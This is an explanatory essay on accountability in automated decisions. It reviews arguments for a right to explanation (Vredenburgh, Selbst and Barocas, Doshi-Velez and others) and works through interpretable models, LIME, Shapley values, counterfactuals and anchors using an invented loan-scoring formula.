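Real judges don't follow such a formula either. In its 2016 Loomis judgment, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS but told them not to let the score determine the sentence. A judge may disregard a high score for one defendant but not for another, and no test of the software will detect that. Selbst and colleagues also warn of a portability trap, in which a developer moves a tool to a new setting and assumes it will still be fair, and a ripple effect, in which people change their behaviour because the tool is there.

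The criticism is right about what the numbers leave out, but it is hard to turn into a test. Selbst and colleagues recommend studying the setting before building anything, and treating the people who use the tool as part of the system. This takes months of fieldwork and doesn't produce a ratio that a city could require by law. A partial remedy is to measure decisions as well as scores. For a hiring tool, that would mean recording whom recruiters interviewed and hired after the software ranked the applicants, including when recruiters ignored the ranking. Gerchick and colleagues likewise call audits of a single tool incomplete, because an applicant may pass through several automated systems and several people before anyone makes an offer.

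## Why should a decision come with reasons?

A single applicant learns very little from an audit of a whole system. Good error rates and proof of a uniform rule would not help the refused loan applicant with the clerical error in her file, because she has to know what decided her own case to learn what that error did. This is the most familiar reason for explaining a decision. Other reasons concern respect for the person, the legitimacy of power and the habits of the decision maker, and they depend on assumptions that hold for only some decisions.

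The explanation can be fairly modest. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) sets out a standard on behalf of a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Under this standard, an explanation should let an observer judge how far a particular input influenced the result, which means answering at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. An answer to the second question would be enough for the refused applicant, because it would point her to the second missed payment.

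### Errors, appeals and better chances

The argument from errors holds only if some decisions rest on false data or bad rules, and somebody who sees the factors will recognise the mistake. The applicant can recognise an error in her payment history, which she knows better than the lender does, but she is much less likely to recognise a bad rule.

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh doubts that anyone would have complained if Behm had had a different father, because few people could tell from the word "red" that anything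 was wrong. She therefore wants decision makers to disclose which test they used and why they consider it appropriate.

The argument from challenge also assumes that somebody can reverse the decision. An explanation then helps a person decide whether to appeal and what to put in the appeal. The explanation need not be about the individual case. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits during the other six, when they earned nothing. The system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and demand money back. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without learning anything more about their own case.

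Planning is different because the applicant accepts the refusal as correct. Suppose she really did miss two payments. Under the lender's formula, she would get below the threshold by staying in her job for four more years, or by cutting her debts from 45% of her income to 25%. Knowing this helps her only if she can do one of these things and the lender keeps the same formula in the meantime. Selbst and Barocas (2018) also argue, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, that such advice teaches people to follow the rules without asking whether the rules are any good, and that it moves responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected.

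### Respect, legitimacy and discipline

Some people would want an explanation even if they could do nothing with it. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without ever telling him the charge. Part of the horror is that nobody treats him as someone who could understand a reason and reply to it. Selbst and Barocas accept that explanations have this inherent value, but they find it hard to weigh against accuracy or fairness. It also gives little guidance about what kind of explanation to provide.

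The psychologist Tom Tyler, who researches procedural justice, found that people may accept a proceeding as fair even when they lose, provided they are treated with respect. That finding could also tempt an institution to offer soothing explanations. Selbst and Barocas worry that when a model is very complex, interactive tools that let people adjust their data and watch the score change might placate them while leaving them with a wrong idea of the rule.

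The argument from legitimacy concerns power over people who cannot opt out of it. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model for evaluating teachers and used its results to help decide whom to fire. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people "by a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation". Vredenburgh uses cases like this one to argue for a right to explanation. On her account, a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, must do so better than the alternatives, and must not burden anyone more than they could reasonably accept.

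The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to influence the rules, adapt their behaviour to them, and hold decision makers to account for mistakes. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as a welfare office or the credit system. She thinks such institutions are neither legitimate nor fair without informed self-advocacy. The right would apply equally to a bureaucracy that used no computers.

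Seth Lazar, another philosopher, treats the public as the audience for explanations. MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises his argument that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary, which opaque systems may make impossible. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, apply similar concerns to courts, where the parties may find it hard to contest an opaque tool that assists the judge.

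Finally, having to give reasons may make the decision maker more careful. The working group mentions company directors, whom society may ask to explain themselves in public even when nothing looks wrong, because they could enrich themselves at shareholders' expense. But the group also cites research showing that having to explain can make people's choices better or worse. An official might choose the option that is easiest to defend instead of the best one. With an automated decision, this pressure can affect only the people who choose the model's data, target and threshold.

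### When the law asks people for reasons

Together, these arguments would support asking for reasons almost everywhere, but no society does so, because explanations take time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that new doctors have to explain their decisions to senior doctors, while experienced doctors do not, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more.

The group identifies three conditions under which people normally expect an explanation:

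1. The decision affects somebody other than the person who made it.
2. It would be useful to know about an error, for example to compensate someone or to decide better next time.
3. There is some reason to suspect an error, such as an improper input, a strange result or a decision maker with something to gain.

A casino has no use for a winning gambler's reasons for betting on red, because it has no recourse and the situation will not recur. But if an automated car suddenly veers off an empty road, that single event is enough to suspect a fault.

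American law requires reasons for some decisions and not others. A judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge a mistake, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness. One justification is that jurors who had to answer to the public might choose popular verdicts over correct ones. Government agencies must give public reasons for a new policy, but for a particular decision under that policy they usually need to show only that it was not arbitrary. Couples once had to prove adultery, abuse or desertion to divorce, but now they need no specific reason.

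Sometimes the law makes reasons irrelevant. Under strict liability, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without showing how the manufacturer arrived at the design. In employment and housing, statistics showing that a practice disproportionately excludes one race or sex can be enough to make the decision maker explain the practice. In those areas, an audit like the one New York requires could lead to an explanation.

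The group recommends that, for now, AI systems should provide explanations wherever the law would require them from a person, so that nobody can use a machine to avoid accountability. It considers this feasible because an explanation need not disclose the model's inner workings, just as a witness need not describe the signals in their neurons. For example, comparing a model's decisions on two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's race, as auditors do in paired tests, could show whether race affected the outcome without revealing the model's weights. Later sections cover these methods and how courts have treated trade secrets.

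The test is harder if the lender never asks about race. The model may still infer race from shopping habits or other data, but the lender can't check for this by changing an input the model doesn't have. The group therefore wants the law to let developers collect data on race, strictly for testing. It also points out that a computer keeps no record of a decision unless someone designs it to. A doctor can often reconstruct a diagnosis from memory years later, but the lender has to decide in advance to save the inputs and the version of the model it used.

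### Is a good record enough?

Selbst and Barocas think accuracy cannot settle whether a rule is acceptable, and one of their examples shows that accuracy can also hide a practical danger. Researchers trained a model to predict complications from pneumonia, and it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because asthmatic patients came to hospital earlier and received faster, more intensive treatment. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would have confirmed its accuracy. But a hospital that relied on it to decide who could safely wait would have delayed the treatment that kept those patients alive. Anyone with a little medical knowledge could see the problem once the rule was visible.

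Defenders of opaque models can reasonably reply that the model correctly predicted deaths under the usual treatment, and that the mistake would lie in using it for a different decision. Medicine already deals with such problems by testing treatments for specific uses. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. If a more accurate model saves more patients, preferring a simpler one could lead to avoidable deaths. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to critics who call that preference a "lethal prejudice".

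The comparison with drugs is strongest where researchers can run a trial. But a doctor who cannot explain how aspirin works can still explain why she gave it to this patient, and others can ask her whether she considered his stomach ulcer. The comparison is even weaker for lending, because a lender's record of success leaves out everyone it refused. An applicant may also object to a factor, such as her choice of friends, even if it predicts default very well.

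Even people who can see the factors behind a decision may not understand why those factors matter. Selbst and Barocas distinguish a model that nobody can follow from one whose rules people can follow but cannot make sense of. One employer's data showed that workers who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. People can easily invent a reason, such as that these workers take more initiative, but it is hard to know whether that reason is true.

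Selbst and Barocas had a similar difficulty with a well-known image classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. While writing their article, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and concluded that the opposite version would have sounded just as convincing. So they also want developers to document why they chose their goal, what constraints they worked under and which options they rejected.

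### Do people explain themselves any better?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Psychologists have long known that people give inaccurate accounts of why they acted. For example, a loan officer may approve a loan because the applicant is well dressed, but sincerely attribute the decision to the applicant's finances. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

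Zerilli and colleagues want automated decisions explained at the level people use with each other. They describe this level with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", in which we explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, a description of her brain cells would add nothing useful. On this view, an applicant should be told that missed payments counted against her, and nobody should insist on an account of the network's internal calculations.

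Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the objection to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if this is so, it is a mistake to think AI should be more transparent. One can accept the first premise and still reject the second. If loan officers cannot give reliable reasons, perhaps they too should have to do better. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation.

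There are practical reasons to ask more of machines than of people in some respects. Loan officers have different prejudices, and an applicant can try another branch, but a single faulty model refuses the same people everywhere. An examiner can also rerun a model's stored decision with one input changed, which is impossible with a loan officer's decision. The worry that jurors will bow to public opinion does not apply to software. People have the advantage in other respects, since a loan officer can respond to an unexpected question, while a system may have no data on a factor that becomes important only during a lawsuit. The objection from double standards works against demands to inspect every part of a neural network, but it is weak against a request for the main factors, a request that Zerilli and colleagues would themselves grant.

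### What explanations cost

*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines several objections to full transparency, including the loss of privacy when datasets become public, gaming by people subject to the decisions, and the loss of a company's competitive edge. These objections are much stronger against publishing everything than against telling one person what decided her case. For example, a lender that tells an applicant she was rejected for missed payments reveals almost nothing useful to its competitors.

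How much gaming matters depends on the factor. An applicant who pays off debts to satisfy the formula becomes a safer borrower, which should benefit the lender. If the formula instead rewarded careful spelling on the application form, disclosing this would lead applicants to improve their spelling without making them more able to repay. Vredenburgh responds that people should be told what causes the outcome the lender cares about, so that they work on that instead of a proxy. This requires the decision maker to know the causes, which a model trained on correlations does not identify.

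The possible loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that requiring an explanation could rule out a solution too complicated to put into words. If the unexplained version makes fewer mistakes overall, they would consider using it and monitoring whether the mistakes fall on protected groups. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, agree that simpler models sometimes perform worse, but they would rather face that trade-off openly than keep the opaque model and attach an explanation afterwards. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* disagrees, arguing that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand a system and justify their decisions.

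### Explanation without power

In 2018, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that seeing inside a system achieves little if the people who see a wrong have no power to change it. Vredenburgh largely agrees. Someone who knows exactly why the state cut off her benefits still needs an appeals process to get them back. But an appeals process is no use to someone who cannot tell whether she has grounds to appeal, which is a reason to provide both an explanation and a way to appeal.

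Vredenburgh adds that people need free expert help. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them that they had forgotten to sign a form.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, fear that explanations can make accountability worse. People judge blame partly by the reasons behind an action, so software that appears to give reasons may seem to deserve blame itself, which takes attention away from the company that built it. Advice about getting a better result also suggests that the person affected was in control. If a loan applicant is told to cut her debts and does not manage to, the next refusal looks like her own fault. Companies can encourage both impressions. An employee who uses the system may also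 take blame that belongs to its designers.

Lima and colleagues infer this from earlier research, including findings that people blame software for bail decisions about as much as they blame judges. They did not test whether adding an explanation shifts blame, so the size of the effect is unknown. They propose binding regulation for developers, who should also ask from the start whether a system needs explanations and prefer models that people can follow directly. A lender could also reduce the problem cheaply by naming, in each refusal letter, the department that set the threshold and can change the decision.

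### Is there a general right?

Recent philosophical work is more sceptical of a right to an explanation for all important decisions. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases such a right would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or a poor way of getting what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

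Their argument has some force. If the refused applicant could inspect her file, she might notice the wrongly recorded missed payment and have it corrected without learning how much it affected the decision. Their claim about rarity is weaker. People who receive no explanation often never discover that a decision was wrong, so complaints are a poor guide to how many such cases exist.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue against basing the right to an explanation on self-advocacy. An explanation that serves self-advocacy must be true and open to independent checking. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision maker has to discover the criteria along the way. Suppose a company is hiring its first head of design and works out what it needs only by talking to candidates. If it had to give reasons that an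 outsider could check, it might fall back on years of experience and miss the best person. Cordasco and Véliz find the same conflict in AI systems, and they would base a duty to give detailed explanations on legality, fairness and trust instead. Their objection applies less to the lender, which chose repayment as its criterion before anyone applied.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes that institutions specify the structure of the reasoning before a system decides anything, so that decisions don't have to be explained afterwards.

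### A refused loan and an emergency brake

All six arguments apply to the loan. The applicant has time to read a letter, knows whether the payment record is accurate, and can complain, save money or apply elsewhere. She cannot easily live without credit, which strengthens the argument from legitimacy. The lender's staff will probably take more care if they expect her to write back. The explanation takes little effort, and a sentence about the missed payments would tell her most of what she needs to know.

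Suppose an automated car travelling at 100 km/h mistakes a plastic bag for a child and brakes hard, and the car behind hits it and injures a passenger. At that speed a car covers about 28 metres every second, so nobody could read a reason, let alone dispute it, before the collision. The argument from planning does not apply to the passenger, who had no application to improve and no rule to follow. The argument from challenge applies only to a claim for compensation, which she may be able to win under strict liability without learning why the car braked.

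Reasons still help to correct errors in driving, though the people who benefit are mostly future passengers. Engineers who learn that the system confused a bag with a child can look for the same fault in every car that runs the software. Manufacturers may also test more carefully if they know an investigator will ask for the reasons. The injured passenger can still reasonably want to know what happened to her, so respect gives her a claim to an explanation afterwards. Legitimacy matters mainly beforehand, when a regulator decides in public how readily cars should brake for uncertain obstacles and how many needless stops to tolerate. Counts of crashes and false alarms will inform that decision more than an explanation of any one stop.

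Some arguments for explaining a car's decision to brake still hold when the explanation comes later, but they all depend on evidence from the moment of braking. If the manufacturer did not design the car to save what its sensors detected and how the software classified it, there may be no evidence left to explain the decision.

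## How is an explanation of one decision produced?

Even when a company has saved everything about a decision, someone still has to work out from the records which factors led to it. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) reviewed 30 survey articles and found over 100 methods for doing this. Most are obscure, with about 82% appearing in fewer than five of the surveys. They define an explanation as an answer to a question, and the best-known methods answer different questions about the same decision.

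A small invented loan model makes the differences easy to check:

z = −2 + 0.06I − 0.8M

I is the applicant's yearly income in thousands of euros and M is the number of missed payments. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a probability, as it did for the earlier lender, but here p is the probability that the applicant will repay, so a higher score is better. The lender approves the loan if p is at least 0.5, that is, if z is at least 0. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has missed one payment gets z = −2 + 2.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and p = 0.40, so the lender refuses her.

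| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Access to the model | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Her data | The whole calculation | The model itself | How did the model reach this score? |
| LIME | Her data and invented cases near it | A weight for each input | Queries | Which inputs raise or lower the score for people like her? |
| Shapley values | Her data and a group to compare her with | A share of the difference for each input | Queries, often very many | Why is her score lower than theirs? |
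| Counterfactual explanation | Her data, the result she wants and a measure of distance | A changed application that succeeds | Queries, though internals speed up the search | What is the smallest change that would have got her the loan? |
| Anchors | Her data and a source of similar cases | An if-then rule | Queries | Which facts were enough for a refusal, whatever the rest? |
| Saliency map | An image and a possible label | A map of the pixels | Internals | Which pixels affect the score for this label most? |
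| Stated reasoning | The case in words | A written account | Only the text | What reasons does the model give? |

### Reading the model itself

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. The loan formula, for example, starts at −2, adds 2.4 for the applicant's income and subtracts 0.8 for her missed payment. The formula also shows that a missed payment lowers the score by the same amount as a drop of about €13,300 in yearly income, because each €1,000 of income adds 0.06 and 0.8/0.06 is about 13.3. This holds for every applicant, so she learns the lender's general policy as well as the reason for her own refusal.

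Doctors use hundreds of linear scores with whole-number weights, which they can add up on paper. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a similar score that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Someone aged 18 to 24 on release gets a point, someone aged 40 or over loses one, and the other three items add points for past arrests. The totals run from −1, a risk of 11.9%, to 4, a risk of 95.3%. An algorithm chose both the items and the points from data.

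A rule list is a series of if-then statements that one reads from the top until one of them fits. For applicants with no more than one missed payment, this list makes the same decisions as the loan formula, apart from rounding:

1. If income is below €33,333, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if there is a missed payment and income is below €46,667, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The second rule catches the applicant, and that rule is her explanation. One of Rudin's rule lists covers the same Florida defendants as ProPublica's study of COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anybody with more than three. According to Rudin it is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. The algorithm behind it looks for the list with the lowest value of

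share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the best list includes an extra rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list can take an enormous amount of computing, but for the Florida data it took less than a minute.

Both the points and the loan formula are rather crude. In the loan formula an extra €1,000 counts the same for someone earning €20,000 as for someone earning €200,000. An additive model replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

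g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

E[y] is the prediction (for the loan, the probability of repayment), and g is a fixed conversion like the one between p and z. Each curve f works as a lookup table. The lender finds the applicant's income on the income curve, reads off a number, does the same for missed payments and adds the numbers to the starting value β₀. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a version called the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which learns the curves by making many tiny corrections, one curve at a time. It can also include a joint table for two inputs, for cases where, say, a missed payment matters less when income is high. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the resulting explanation of a single prediction is exact.

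People disagree about how much less accurate such models are. Rudin writes that for data in tables with meaningful columns there is often no significant difference. Nori and colleagues compared models at predicting income from census data, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The EBM and LightGBM, an opaque model that combines many decision trees, both scored 0.928, and a plain linear formula scored 0.907. But Nori and colleagues built the EBM, and they ran every model on its default settings. On *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for predictions from tables, the top fifteen entries are all boosted trees (the family LightGBM belongs to) or neural networks. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists EBMs and linear formulas among the models tested on the benchmark's 51 datasets, so they were included but ranked lower.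 That ranking doesn't show how much accuracy a lender would lose on its own records, but the lender can find out by training both kinds of model on them.

Even a model with a simple form can be hard to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that if hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if they can see every weight. And for photographs or free text, a model that adds up one curve per pixel or word would usually predict badly.

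### LIME: a simple copy of the model near one case

Suppose the lender keeps its formula secret, but an investigator may submit made-up applications and see the probabilities. The investigator then needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after an opaque model has given its output. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed one called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It fits a simple formula that imitates the opaque model for cases close to the applicant's. LIME is a feature attribution method, meaning that it gives each input a number for its share in the output. It has four steps:

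1. Invent applicants by altering the real applicant's data.
2. Ask the model for the probability of each one.
3. Give each invented applicant a weight of e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real applicant and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear formula to the probabilities, so that errors on nearby applicants count more than errors on distant ones.

In symbols, if f is the opaque model, g the simple formula and π(x′) the weight of an invented applicant x′, LIME looks for the g with the lowest value of

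Σ π(x′)(f(x′) − g(x′))² + Ω(g)

Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. It can, for example, forbid more than ten inputs.

Here are seven cases for the loan, with σ set at €20,000 and one missed payment counting as far away as €10,000 of income:

| Income (€) | Missed payments | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 (the applicant) | 1 | 0.401 | 1.00 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.78 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.78 |
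| 0 | 1 | 0.057 | 0.02 |
| 80,000 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.02 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.78 |
| 40,000 | 2 | 0.231 | 0.78 |

The invented cases lie symmetrically around the real one, which makes the best fit easy to calculate. For income, one multiplies each weight by the difference in income (in thousands) and by the probability, adds these up, and divides by the sum of each weight times the squared difference:

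[0.78 × 10 × (0.550 − 0.269) + 0.02 × 40 × (0.881 − 0.057)] / [0.78 × 200 + 0.02 × 3,200] = 2.85/220 = 0.013

So near this applicant, another €1,000 of income raises the probability by about 1.3 percentage points. Each missed payment lowers it by about 18 points, from the same calculation, (0.231 − 0.599)/2. The formula hidden from the investigator has slopes of 1.4 and 19 points at her exact position, so the copy is decent. If all the cases counted equally, the figure for income would drop to 1.05 points, because the people earning nothing and those earning €80,000 are on the flatter ends of the curve.

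Real LIME software uses thousands of random cases and treats tables a little differently. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the software needs a set of typical data to divide each input into bands, by default four with equal numbers of people. It then fits a weight for each input, based on whether invented applicants fall in the same band as the real one. The result might read "income between €36,000 and €47,000: −0.12", where the number is a weight for being in that band, not a slope.

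Choosing σ is difficult. A very large value makes LIME approximate the whole model, while a very small one leaves only cases in the applicant's own bands, with nothing to compare them to. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for a linear model the weights are, on average, proportional to the true slopes, but they also found settings that make an important input disappear from the explanation. In an example from *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), using five bands instead of four pushes every weight close to zero.

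For text, LIME deletes words, and for images it greys out patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The program turned out to rely on words like "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism group. The same paper describes the classifier of wolves and huskies that confused Selbst and Barocas. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained it badly on purpose, using pictures in which the snow was behind the wolves. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, of whom 10 trusted it. After the students had seen LIME's explanations, only 3 did. The test was small and the fault was planted, but finding faults of that kind is a large part of what developers want from LIME.

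### Shapley values: sharing out a difference

An applicant may care less about slopes than about why she did worse than other people. Shapley values address this by dividing the difference between her score and an average score among the model's inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members, and here the inputs take the place of the members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of Shapley values for explaining models and called their version SHAP.

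That requires someone to compare her with. Suppose the lender's past applicants come in ten equally common types, with an income of €30,000, €40,000, €50,000, €60,000 or €70,000 and either no missed payments or one. The average applicant then has an income of €50,000 and 0.5 missed payments, and the average z is −2 + 3 − 0.4 = 0.6. Our applicant's z of −0.4 is 1 lower.

The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

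The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among other people. With two inputs there are only four such averages:

- neither input fixed: 0.6
- only her income fixed: −2 + 2.4 − 0.4 = 0
- only her missed payment fixed: −2 + 3 − 0.8 = 0.2
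- both fixed: −0.4

The factor with the factorials is ½ in each case, so

income: ½(0 − 0.6) + ½(−0.4 − 0.2) = −0.6

missed payments: ½(0.2 − 0.6) + ½(−0.4 − 0) = −0.4

Together they account for the whole difference of −1. For a linear model whose inputs vary independently, a shortcut is to multiply each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average: 0.06 × (40 − 50) = −0.6 and −0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.4.

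Both orders give the same answer here, but averaging them matters when inputs interact. A lender might approve only people who earn at least €45,000 and have no missed payments. We can compare our applicant with somebody who earns €50,000 and has never missed a payment. If we switch that person's income and payment record to our applicant's one at a time, the first switch turns approval into refusal and the second adds nothing, whichever order we use. Shapley's formula averages the two orders, so it attributes half of the change to each input.

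Lundberg and Lee show that within a broad class of attribution methods, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The inputs' shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline (local accuracy), an absent input gets zero (missingness), and if a model changes so that an input contributes more, its share does not fall (consistency). *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives the uniqueness proof in detail.

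The theorem doesn't determine which customer to compare the applicant with, though. If the lender compares her with a customer who earns €45,000, has no missed payments and has a z of 0.7, her income contributes −0.3 and her missed payment −0.8. The missed payment is now the main factor, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both calculations are correct, so a lender that has to name its main reason for a refusal could pick the comparison that gives the reason it prefers.

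The number of sets S doubles with every additional input, so 20 inputs produce more than a million combinations. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore queries the model on only a sample of them. It then fits a weighted linear formula, much as LIME does, but chooses the weights so that the result approximates the Shapley values. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills them in with values from other people's files, usually assuming that the inputs are unrelated. If high earners rarely miss payments, some of the combinations it tests will be unrealistic, such as a high income with many missed payments.

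### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest application that succeeds

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, which the applicant cannot read directly from these numbers. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people such statements so that they would not need to understand the model. Our applicant has two simple ones. If she had no missed payments, her z would be 0.4 and her probability 0.60. Alternatively, an income of about €46,700 would just bring her z to 0.

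Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals by solving this problem for the changed application x′:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the score she needs, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the real application and the changed one. The first term penalises falling short of the target score, and the second penalises changes to the real application. The program starts with a small λ and raises it until the changed application's score is close enough to the target.

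To add up changes in euros and changes in missed payments, one needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), its typical distance from the middle value:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Among the ten types of applicant the median income is €50,000, and the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 thousand, so the MAD is €10,000. For missed payments it is 0.5. Raising her income by €6,667 is thus a change of 0.67, while removing the missed payment is a change of 1/0.5 = 2, so the higher income is the nearer counterfactual. With f as the score z and a target of 0, the search goes like this:

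- at λ = 1, missing the target costs so little that the best x′ is the original application
- at λ = 10, the best x′ has an income of about €45,300
- at λ = 100, it has an income of about €46,500, and higher values approach €46,667

The missed payment never changes, because adding up absolute differences tends to produce solutions that alter few inputs. But which solution is nearest depends on the scale. If incomes varied less and their MAD were €3,000, the raise would be a change of 2.2, and removing the missed payment would be nearer. If more than half of all applicants had no missed payments, the MAD of that input would be zero and the lender would need another scale.

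An experiment in the paper shows that a poor choice of distance measure can produce unrealistic answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, college grades and entrance exam scores. They then asked what would have to change for a student to get an average result. With ordinary squared distance, one student with a college average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally stops around 4. When they adjusted the distance for the spread of each input, the answer was 2.9 and a much better exam score.

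The search had also produced fractional and negative values for race until race was restricted to 0 or 1. After that, the counterfactuals for black students included changing their race to white, which is evidence that the network used race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way of getting a different result.

Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, because the nearest one may be useless to them. Our applicant cannot undo a missed payment but may be able to earn more, though whether such advice helps her depends on much besides the calculation. The search that Wachter and colleagues use relies on the model's gradients, so it works best with access to the model's internals. Other programs use trial and error, and Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!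 Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, note that these usually find a close counterfactual but not the closest one. Counterfactuals for photographs can be uninformative, because a neural network may give a different answer after changes that people can barely see, and the person affected would learn little from two pictures that look the same.

### Anchors: facts that were enough

People are tempted to apply an explanation of one case to others. A LIME explanation of "This movie is not bad" may show that the word "not" counted in favour of a positive review, and a reader could wrongly conclude that it always does. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) tried to prevent this mistake with rules that specify when they apply. An anchor is a set of conditions that the case meets and that are almost always enough for the same result, whatever the other inputs are. A rule's precision is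 the share of cases meeting its conditions that get the same output, and it usually has to be at least 95%. Its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions. *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes reusing rules to speed up the method, gives the same definitions, and the best rule is the one with the largest coverage among those that are precise enough.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds conditions. For our applicant and the ten types, it runs as follows:

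| Rule | Cases that fit | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| At least one missed payment | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Income of at most €40,000 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Both conditions | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Income is the better first condition but isn't enough alone, so the search adds the missed payment and stops. The anchor is "if income is at most €40,000 and there is a missed payment, refuse", with a coverage of 20%. The formula shows that the rule would hold up to an income of almost €46,667, but the search couldn't find this because it only had incomes in steps of €10,000. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists the need to divide continuous inputs into bands and the amount of sampling required among the method's limitations.

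A real model has too many possible cases to list, so the program generates sample cases by keeping the facts in the rule fixed and varying the rest. It then queries the model about each one. It uses most of its queries on the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart, and accepts a rule once the results give sufficient confidence that its precision is high enough.

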